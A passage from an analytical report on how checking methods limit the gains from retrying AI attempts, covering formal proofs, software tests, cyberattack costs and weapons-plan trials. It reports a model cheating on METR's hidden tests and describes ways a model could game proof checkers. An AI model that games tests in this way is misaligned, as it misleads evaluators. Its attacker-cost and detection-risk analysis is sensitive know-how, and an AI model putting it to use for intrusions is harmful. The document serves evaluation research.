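By this measure, the three frontier judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and ten judges built from small open models, with a correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5. The measure describes how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate they are. The majority vote of the three frontier judges was right on 93.3% of the pairs, and adding weaker, more independent judges did not improve that result. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, however, the three judges averaged 71% and their majority vote scored only 68%.

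Using a different kind of judge or giving it more time to reason may not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automatic judge. Even at high reasoning effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Selection inside a single attempt

Reasoning models often try an approach, check it and start again before giving an answer, so one attempt may already contain several candidates and a choice between them. Lu and colleagues searched attempts for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The models that checked themselves most while solving also gained almost nothing from judging their finished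 answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the earlier checking explains the small gain. This is plausible, but such a phrase doesn't show that the check found anything, and the models were not at the frontier.

In a small test from the video experiments, Muse, a newer reasoning model, beat the majority vote by 2.8 points on Video-Holmes and 7.9 on TempCompass when it judged Qwen's attempts. When it judged its own, it beat the vote by 0.8 points on Video-Holmes and fell 0.4 short on TempCompass. The difference on TempCompass may be partly because the vote among Muse's attempts was already right 87.5% of the time, which left less to gain. Qwen did no better as its own judge on TempCompass, where it picked the most common answer 95.1% of the time.

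*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) proposes directly measuring how well an agent chooses among the candidate solutions it produces within a single attempt. If an agent ends up with one correct proof and one flawed proof, picking at random would submit the correct one half the time. The agent's selection gain is how much more often than that it submits the correct proof. The average includes only runs that contain a correct solution, so that failing to find a correct solution isn't counted as choosing badly.

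If the model already does this checking during an attempt, pass@1 includes the benefit, and adding a gain measured on older models would count it twice. Asking the model to judge its finished attempts mostly repeats a check that the remaining errors have already passed. Pass@n can still be well above pass@1. For example, GPT-5.5 solved 9 percentage points more of Terminal-Bench with five attempts than with one. For a user whose only judge is the same model, pass@1 is the safer estimate, or the majority vote if the answers can be compared and a trial on questions with known answers shows that voting helps. To recover more of the difference, the user needs information that the model lacked when it wrote the attempts, such as the result of running a program.

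## Checking software and mathematics with tests, proofs and expert readers

A user can check programs and mathematical proofs without relying on a language model. A computer can run the program or go through a formal proof step by step, and an expert can read either one. The table lists four checks, starting with the one that is most trustworthy when it accepts an answer.

| Check | What an acceptance shows | What can still be wrong | Who has it |
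|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The proof establishes the formal statement | The formal statement differs from the original question | Anyone who can state the question formally |
| Hidden test suite | The program gives the expected results on tests its author didn't see | The tests miss a fault, or the author got hold of them | The evaluator, and seldom the user |
| Tests the user writes | The program does what the user thought of testing | The user forgot a case or expected the wrong result | Anyone who can write good tests |
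| Expert's reading | One expert found no serious fault | The expert overlooked something | Anyone who can get an expert's time |

Expert reading comes last because experts overlook things and disagree with each other. It is still needed because only someone who understands the subject can notice that a theorem or test specifies the wrong thing.

### Formal proofs

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A flawed argument can pass only if the software has a bug, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says such false passes are probably extremely rare.

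In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom use Lean to check models' answers to 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture. Because there is no answer key, the evaluator relies on the same checker that a user would have. The user can therefore recognise any proof that the evaluator counts, so the verifier gap is zero.

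A model could still try to get a worthless proof accepted by proving a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or assuming the conclusion as an axiom. A program called Comparator blocks these tricks. It requires the theorem and its definitions to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel on a system the model can't reach.

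Comparator can't check whether the trusted copy matches the question the mathematician had in mind. If a formal statement about whole numbers accidentally includes zero and is false for zero, a model can "disprove" the conjecture in one line. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public library. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, reviewed them. Epoch AI still warns that errors may exist.

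Five models made one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, less systematically and with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
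|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. A user would also have to pay for the failed attempts, but would always know which ones had failed.

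The increase from two to five is weak evidence that retrying helps, because longer attempts probably mattered more than additional ones. Every success on conjectures 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, which would have exceeded the benchmark's budget.

Lean may also reject a correct argument because the model fails to put it into formal language, especially if the argument relies on known results that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive one deep result from scratch. A proof assistant therefore has a false-pass rate of practically zero but a low true-pass rate on such problems. Retrying doesn't help much, since every attempt that uses the same argument runs into the same gap in the library.

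### Tests that only the evaluator has

SWE-bench checks a repair by running tests from the software project, and the model doesn't see these tests while it works. Developers usually write such tests together with the repair, so a user who has just found a fault doesn't have them yet. Brown and colleagues repaired 56% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite by making 250 attempts at each and using the hidden tests to pick out the successes. A user could reach that score only with tests that were just as good.

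Some users do have such an oracle. Someone translating a program into another language, or making it faster, can compare the new version with the old one on as many inputs as they like. The comparison may still miss a fault that appears only on unusual inputs, and Brown and colleagues note that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers.

Users may also have to pay for access to an oracle. In another of its benchmarks, FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI asks for mathematical objects, such as a curve with certain properties, that a specially written program can check. It sells access to these programs, and in mid-2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. Adamczewski and Bloom report that two problems were removed in July 2026 because their checkers couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

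Hidden tests are reliable only while they stay hidden. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how many hours a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more such cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

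| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Excluding the attempts gives such a wide interval because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

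A user who needs working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that only passes the test is no use to them. Best-of-n scoring makes the problem worse, because each extra attempt is another chance to cheat, and a selector that relies on the test can't distinguish a cheating attempt from a real solution.

### Tests that a user or a model writes

A user without hidden tests can write his own or have a model write them. In Brown's (2025) Oxford master's thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, a model produced ten candidate repairs for each SWE-bench fault and revised each one using the results of running it. The model also wrote tests, and candidates received votes for passing them. The best selection method combined these votes with a model's direct choice, and recovered about half of the difference between one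 attempt and coverage.

A selection efficiency of about 50% is good compared with the selectors described so far. The language-model judge that Kwok and colleagues used on SWE-bench Verified reached 25%, though with different models and pools of attempts. A user can also apply Brown's method without knowing anything about the repair. However, he needs a version of the project's code that runs, and he still loses about half of the improvement he would get from selecting with the hidden tests.

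Part of the loss may come from the tests themselves. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, from August 2026, compares two ways of using the same model to check programs. In one, the model reads a program and judges whether it is correct. In the other, it writes a test suite, which the researchers run on programs that a much more thorough suite has already marked. The judgments had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, where 1 means the model accepts every correct program and no wrong one. But only 19% to 42% of the correct programs passed the test suites.

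The suites usually failed because they tested for requirements that weren't in the instructions. Suppose a task asks for a program that averages a list of numbers and doesn't mention empty lists. A model might add a test that expects an error message for an empty list, and a program that returns zero would then fail. The formulas for an imperfect verifier assume that each correct attempt has its own chance of passing, so rejecting correct attempts only means that the user needs more of them. But an added requirement is the same for every attempt. If the model always returns zero for an empty list, none of its attempts will pass, however many it makes.

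Most of these results come from open models that wrote each suite in one go, without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced the difference between judging and test writing from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus, but didn't help GPT-5.1.

The models were much better at choosing test inputs than at working out the correct outputs. After the researchers replaced the wrong expected outputs with those of a correct program, the suites still caught 94% of wrong programs. A simpler remedy is to throw away any suite that rejects a program known to be correct. This lowered the share of correct programs rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the suites. Correcting the expected outputs before this filtering left 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites.

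Both remedies require a correct program, which users asking for a new program don't have. They can still have a model choose the inputs and check the outputs themselves, at least when they can recognise a correct output. They can also take a majority vote on the outputs.

Reading a model's answer key won't reliably reveal what is missing from it. When researchers planted mistakes in lists of acceptable answers, models noticed a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one. A user reading a test suite presumably has the same difficulty noticing a case that nobody thought to test.

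### Why retrying against weak tests can do harm

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, by three Princeton researchers, tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its program passed the tests, as many researchers hoped in 2024. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems whose tests cover few cases. The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more often its passing programs were wrong. The researchers concluded that no number of attempts would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

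They also found that, if a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten. To see why, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It is right half the time on 50 of them and never right on the other 50. The tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and the user stops at the first program that passes.

With one attempt per task, the user gets 25 correct programs and about 4 wrong ones. With up to four attempts, he gets 45 correct and 12 wrong, and with up to ten, 48 correct and 22 wrong. With up to a hundred, he still gets 48 correct, but 52 wrong. The later attempts go almost entirely to tasks that the model can't do, where sampling ends early only if a wrong program passes the tests. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a limit of four attempts is best, and a limit of a hundred leaves the user worse off than not using the model.

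The Princeton experiments used models and problems that are now old, so the exact number of attempts doesn't apply to newer ones. The argument still holds wherever a model faces tasks beyond its ability and the tests sometimes pass wrong work. Users can protect themselves by limiting the number of attempts in advance and by being more suspicious of a program that passes only after many failures than of one that passes on the first try.

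### Code that passes and that nobody would accept

A program can pass good tests and still be unacceptable to its *maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes go into it. METR (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgement. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They could accept a repair or ask for changes and give the main reason.

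The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had originally accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model whose repairs did as well as the humans' would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. On average, the share of tasks with an acceptable repair was 24 percentage points lower than the share with a repair that passed.

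Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the fault or broke other parts of the program, so the tests had missed a real error. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those flaws matter to a project that will maintain the code for years, but hardly at all to someone who wants to run a program once. The size of the verifier gap therefore depends partly on what the user wants to do with the result.

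The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a good repair. The maintainers also reviewed repairs for 27 faults where the tests had rejected the model's work, and found a good repair for only one. The maintainers themselves were less consistent. They turned down almost a third of the human repairs that their own projects had once accepted, although they rated 85% of these repairs as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. A strict reader choosing from ten attempts may therefore reject a repair that another reader would accept.

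METR cautions against treating these figures as a limit on what AI can do. The models could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally would, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind today's best.

A rejected repair can still save time. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study of much larger software changes, estimated that repairs that passed the human-written tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average before a project could accept them. The original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours on the same changes. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that an attempt an evaluator would mark as a failure could do about two thirds of the job for a user able to finish it, though it would help other users much less.

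### 722 manuscripts

Research mathematics shows what happens when attempts become easy to generate but expert readers remain scarce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took the computing equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That is roughly one published family for every 11 problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has said that OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed on.

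Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results together with work to formalise their proofs in Lean. Only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 results had a formal proof and about 216 did not.

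A human reader still has to check that the formal statements of the 156 match the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed this. For this check, an expert has to read only the theorem and its definitions, which is much less work than following the entire argument, as the other 216 require.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on that argument. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised another 14. Nobody can read 722 research manuscripts in a day, so the three withdrawals don't show that the error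 rate is low. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Expert readers also set manuscripts aside for reasons other than mistakes. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, and that only one had a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. That proof may be correct, but readers usually reject an argument they can't follow, so bad writing lowers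 the true-pass rate of expert review.

Formal proofs nevertheless made some of the release usable immediately. By 29 October, Epoch AI's results page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's release. None of the 68 had a known solution two months earlier. The $300 benchmark run is therefore a poor guide to what a company with a stronger model and more computing power could achieve.

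The First Proof project, which uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, gives a better idea of how many attempts experts reject. OpenAI ran a model on the ten problems of an earlier round and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In the second round, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and had thirty experts referee the 39 submissions. At least one submission passed for seven of the problems.

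If each system submitted at most one proof per problem, the referees passed between 7 and 28 of the 39 submissions. They judged novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, so some of those they rejected may have contained correct proofs.

The score of seven out of ten is an oracle score over four systems. With two or three referees for each submission, the organisers needed between 78 and 117 expert reviews to compute it, or about ten per problem. They would need a similar number to evaluate another four systems.

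## What a cyberattacker can see, and what each attempt costs

The organisers of First Proof needed about ten expert reviews per problem to find out which proofs worked. Someone trying to break into a computer system often needs none, because he can tell whether an attempt worked by checking whether he can now read a protected file.

### Why a working intrusion confirms itself

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that cyberattacks are unusually well suited to repeated attempts because attackers can easily tell when one succeeds. A successful attacker usually gains new access or obtains hidden information, so he can recognize success without understanding how the attempt worked.

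Evaluators build the same signal into their tests. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, they hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful intruder can read it. The American and British governments' AI institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), reported pass@n for tasks on which a user can efficiently check whether the model succeeded and retry if it didn't. When they tested OpenAI's o1 on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public competitions, pass@1 was 35% and pass@10 was 45%. A user who could recognise a flag would have gained those ten percentage points without any skill in judging attacks.

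With newer models, the user has to contribute even less. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a set of challenges from an earlier RAND study. Nearly all the human participants in that study had failed the harder challenges, even with a 2025 chatbot and eight hours to work. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour and all of them for less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human helper only dealt with programs that had stopped responding.

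An attacker who wants one particular file can tell when he has it, but one who asks for "any serious weakness" gets a list of claims that somebody has to check. Wei and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the verifiers for cybersecurity tasks inherently perfect. Wiz, a security company, and Irregular, which sells evaluations of AI models, tested agents on ten web security challenges. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that agents without a flag to find tended to report false positives, exaggerate minor findings and confuse useful access with noise.

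### Trying m attempts out of n

Suppose an attacker has n attempts ready, can't tell which of them would work, and can try only m on the target. If he picks at random, his chance of success is the share of all possible groups of m attempts that contain at least one correct one. The formula for estimating pass@m from n attempts calculates exactly this share, so averaging over tasks gives a simple rule:

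score without a selector = pass@m

If 5 of an attacker's 100 generated attempts would work and he chooses which to try at random, he succeeds 5% of the time with one try, 42% with ten and 97% with fifty. If he can try all 100, he reaches the oracle score. If he can try only ten, generating a thousand attempts instead of a hundred doesn't help unless he has a selector. A selector that does better than chance puts his success rate between pass@m and pass@n, where m is the number of attempts he can try and n is the number he generates.

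The rule assumes that each try gives a clear answer, which physical experiments often don't, and that a failed try leaves the target unchanged. The second assumption holds for an attacker working on a file on his own computer, who can restart from the same state as often as he likes, so Wei and colleagues measure his performance by pass@k. A live system may lock an account or block the attacker's connection after a failure, so for such targets they allow one try and use pass@1. Many real systems probably tolerate some failures but not an unlimited number.

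### Cost per success

Where failure has no consequences, the test budget is a matter of money. An attempt that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

At $5 per attempt and a 1% success rate, a success costs $500 on average. Many attackers can afford that, even though a 1% success rate sounds like near-failure. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report the average cost per success beside the success rate. Irregular has a commercial interest in how developers evaluate their models, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. OpenAI has reported this figure for Irregular's challenges in an update to its GPT-5.2 documentation.

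Two of Irregular's challenges show why the success rate can mislead. On a cryptography challenge, a leading model of the time succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224. On a network challenge, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts, but each attempt cost $40.18 on average, so a success cost $965.

The $965 figure is partly due to the limit Irregular set on the length of each attempt. Successful attempts at the network challenge cost $7.15 on average because they ended when the model found the flag, while failed ones could continue up to the limit. If Irregular had capped each attempt at $15 without losing any successes, the average cost per success, including failed attempts, would have been at most about $360.

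The actual cost of a success can also be far from the average. With a 1% success rate, there is a 37% chance that the first hundred attempts all fail, and reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300 attempts, or $1,500 at $5 each. If an evaluator sees no successes, the strength of that evidence depends on how much they spent. A hundred failures at $5 each are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, which would mean an average cost per success as low as about $170. Irregular makes the same point by contrasting a task that is still unsolved after $10,000 with one that the evaluator gave up on after $2.

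The measure can also show when a weaker model is the better buy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models that anyone can download with models that stay on their developers' servers. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. But a low price helps only if the model can do the task. A full-length attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far into the network.

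In the joint tests by Wiz and Irregular, models from 2025 solved nine of the ten challenges. The expected cost per success was under $1 for six of them and between $1 and $10 for the other three. Bounties for similar weaknesses in real systems ranged from $2,000 to $27,500. The costs per success exclude building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone who supervises it.

They also assume that the attacker already knows where to look. When the researchers asked the agents to find weaknesses anywhere in the domain that hosted the challenges, the agents missed some of the nine. The flags they did find cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, because the agents jumped between sites instead of following up promising leads. Each success still cost $1 to $10, so the increase would probably deter few attackers. If the same factor applied to Irregular's network challenge, the cost would rise from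 $965 to as much as $2,400.

In a real investigation, an agent spent an hour and about 500 actions looking for the weakness behind a security incident and didn't find it. It had started from partial results and never looked beyond them. A human investigator widened the search and found the weakness in about five minutes. This is only one case, and the agent is no longer current, but it shows that the effort needed for each success can depend heavily on who directs the search.

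### When a failed attempt ends the campaign

Irregular recommends the cost measure for attackers who have many possible targets, can retry freely and need only an occasional success. It recommends a different analysis for an attacker who wants to breach one particular system and must avoid detection. In that case, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close off the attacker's route.

Let d be the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign, and S the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds if money is no limit. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails but the campaign survives, he is back where he started, with the same chance S. So

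S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success rate per attempt | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

The left-hand column is the oracle score with unlimited attempts, and the right-hand column is pass@1. Even a small risk of discovery removes most of the advantage of retrying when successes are rare, but much less of it when a model succeeds 60% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred tries with no risk of discovery would produce at least one success 63% of the time. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, the attacker gets only about nine tries on average before succeeding or being stopped.

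This is the false-pass formula with d in place of the false-pass rate and a true-pass rate of 100%. In both cases, a wrong attempt can end the search, because a verifier accepts it or a defender notices it, and more attempts don't help.

An attacker with many targets can move on to another when he is detected, so detection doesn't end his campaign, but it can add to his costs. With p at 1% and d at 10%, he loses about ten targets for every success. If another target costs him nothing, his cost per success stays at $500. If each costs $100 to prepare, the lost targets add about $990.

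The formula treats d as constant, although defenders who have noticed one failure are likely to watch more closely for the next. The value of d also depends on the defender. When AISI ran autonomous agents against a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity as a security event. An organisation relying only on such a system might have a d close to zero.

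### Seeing each stage succeed

Many intrusions require several stages, and an attacker who can see whether each stage succeeded doesn't have to start over after every failure. Suppose an intrusion has five stages, each with a 30% chance of success per try, and the attacker can try each stage up to five times. The attacker completes a given stage with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and all five with probability 0.83⁵, or about 40%.

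If the attacker instead learns only at the end whether everything worked, he must pass all five stages in a single run. The probability of that is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and five runs give him a 1.2% chance. An attacker who sees the result of each stage is 33 times as likely to succeed, though both make at most 25 tries at individual stages. With no limit on tries, the attacker who sees each result would need about 17 on average, compared with more than 2,000, or about 410 whole runs, for the one who sees only the final result.

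The example assumes that completed stages stay completed and that the model is as good at each stage within a sequence as it is when that stage is tested alone. The second assumption is often false. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, notes that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Multiplying success rates from separate tests can therefore overestimate the success rate for the whole sequence.

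Progress can also carry over from one attempt to the next. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use another model's earlier progress on the same system, which saved it time and money. If the defender doesn't fully undo an earlier intrusion, later attempts are easier than the first. A formula that treats the attempts as independent then understates the attacker's chances.

An AI agent that sees the result of each action already gets much of this benefit within a single attempt, so its pass@1 includes many small retries. Starting over five more times may add little to that score. Evaluators can sometimes see more than the attacker. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which tests models on real phones, databases and other systems, evaluators place distinctive names or files behind security boundaries. If such a name appears in the model's reasoning, they know the model got past that boundary, even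 if it never reached the goal.

### Spending a small budget on a better attacker

A fixed number of identical attempts can understate the threat, because the attacker may spend part of his budget on improving the agent. Wei and colleagues gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost less than $36, and allowed him no outside help. His agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open programming model. They tested five ways of spending the budget:

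- making more attempts
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the procedure that the agent follows

The main test set contained 36 challenges from a competition for high school students. The original agent solved 58% of them with one attempt. Within the eight-hour budget, rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. It did better than repeating the same prompt because each new attempt made use of the last failure. An evaluator who reports only pass@k for identical prompts, as developers do when they publish pass@12 scores, would miss this gain.

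Most of the improvement that took little computing power was available only against targets that the attacker can reset. An attacker who gets one try at a live system has to improve the agent beforehand on similar tasks, by training or redesigning it, which takes more computing power. Still, training on 33 successful attempts improved the model's results on challenges it hadn't seen. Longer training raised pass@1 on the practice challenges but lowered pass@k at larger k, as it does in reasoning models. Longer training is therefore worthwhile for an attacker who gets only one try, but not for one who can retry freely.

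The 40% came from an older model on challenges that are too easy for today's systems, so it doesn't transfer to a current model. Wei and colleagues also recommend increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and reporting that it has. This is a good way to measure what a model can do, but the resulting score applies to an attacker only if they can also keep trying for that long.

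### What a simulated range leaves out

Evaluators test whole attacks on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks of many machines. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

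Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a true rate from 26% to 88%. Even if the true rate did double, a small improvement in the model could explain it. In a task with 32 equally difficult steps, raising the chance of completing each step from 96.3% to 98.4% raises the chance of completing all of them from 30% to 60%.

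How much the improvement helps an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. If the attacker can make three attempts regardless of failures, the two results correspond to a 71% and a 97% chance of at least one success. If any failure ends the campaign, the chances are 30% and 60%. We can't tell from the range which comparison is more realistic, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The models also start with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

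The tests also told the models when they had succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much such feedback helps on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, where models could submit repeated answers to each task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points to the score when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. On a set of software faults, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The other three benchmarks showed no statistically significant effect on success.

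Even the gain without feedback is partly an oracle score, because a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They had no cyber results without feedback, so the size of this effect on AISI's tests is unknown. It is probably small where the attacker's goal is as definite as a flag, because he could get much the same information from the target. The absence of defenders from the tests is a more serious omission.

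AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has more defences than earlier ranges, with automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in, but it still has no defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all the runs they completed. The median cost was $429 per solve for GPT-6 Astra and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. When every attempt succeeds, pass@1 equals pass@n and the cost per success is the cost of one attempt. The number of attempts an attacker gets therefore no longer matters on this range, and the main uncertainty is how closely it resembles a real network.

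Some of the differences made the test easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the usual protections on the machines, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network had no human or AI security staff to respond to an attack. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He also said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

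AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is fair for the models' ability on this network, since better tools or a larger budget could improve it. But the models could succeed less often against a defended network, where security staff could stop an attack that would have worked on the range.

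Defenders would have plenty of time to notice and stop an attack. The median run took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. If defenders had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intrusion and stopping it, a 42.6-hour attack would finish without being stopped about 1% of the time, and a 15.4-hour attack about 20% of the time. FrontierCyber keeps the real systems' own protections, but it doesn't yet penalize setting off alerts either. Irregular mentions such penalties only as a possible addition.

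## Why success is hard to check in biological and chemical weapons tasks

A cyberattacker can often see at once whether he can open the file he wanted, but someone following a written plan for a biological or chemical weapon has to carry it out with real materials and equipment to learn whether it works. This can take weeks, uses up supplies and may attract attention. If the attempt fails, he may not know whether the plan was wrong or he made a mistake in following it. He also has to choose a plan before he starts, usually without the knowledge to tell a good one from a bad one.

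### Trials that can fail for two reasons

Someone who tries out m attempts picked at random reaches pass@m, but only if each trial shows clearly whether the attempt was right. To extend this rule to laboratory work, let q be the share of plans that are right, and r the chance that a right plan works when this person carries it out. If wrong plans never work, a trial of a randomly chosen plan succeeds with probability qr. For m trials of different plans,

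chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − qr)ᵐ

Suppose 5% of a model's plans are right. A set of 100 plans then has a 99% chance of including at least one right plan, which is the pass@100 score. A person who can test only three plans has a 14% chance of finding a right one, even if each test shows conclusively whether the plan is right. If a right plan works only 30% of the time because the person makes mistakes carrying it out, the chance of success in three trials falls to 4%. That is slightly below the 5% pass@1 score, so even pass@1 can overstate what such a person can do.

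He also learns little from a failure. One failure lowers the chance that the plan was right from 5% to only 3.6%, so he can't rule the plan out as he could if trials were conclusive. He would need 67 trials on average to succeed, which would take five and a half years at one trial a month. If each failure also had a 10% chance of exposing and ending the project, his chance of ever succeeding would be 13%, by the same formula as for a cyberattacker who risks detection.

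The table shows the chance of success in three trials for people who differ in judgement and in manual skill.

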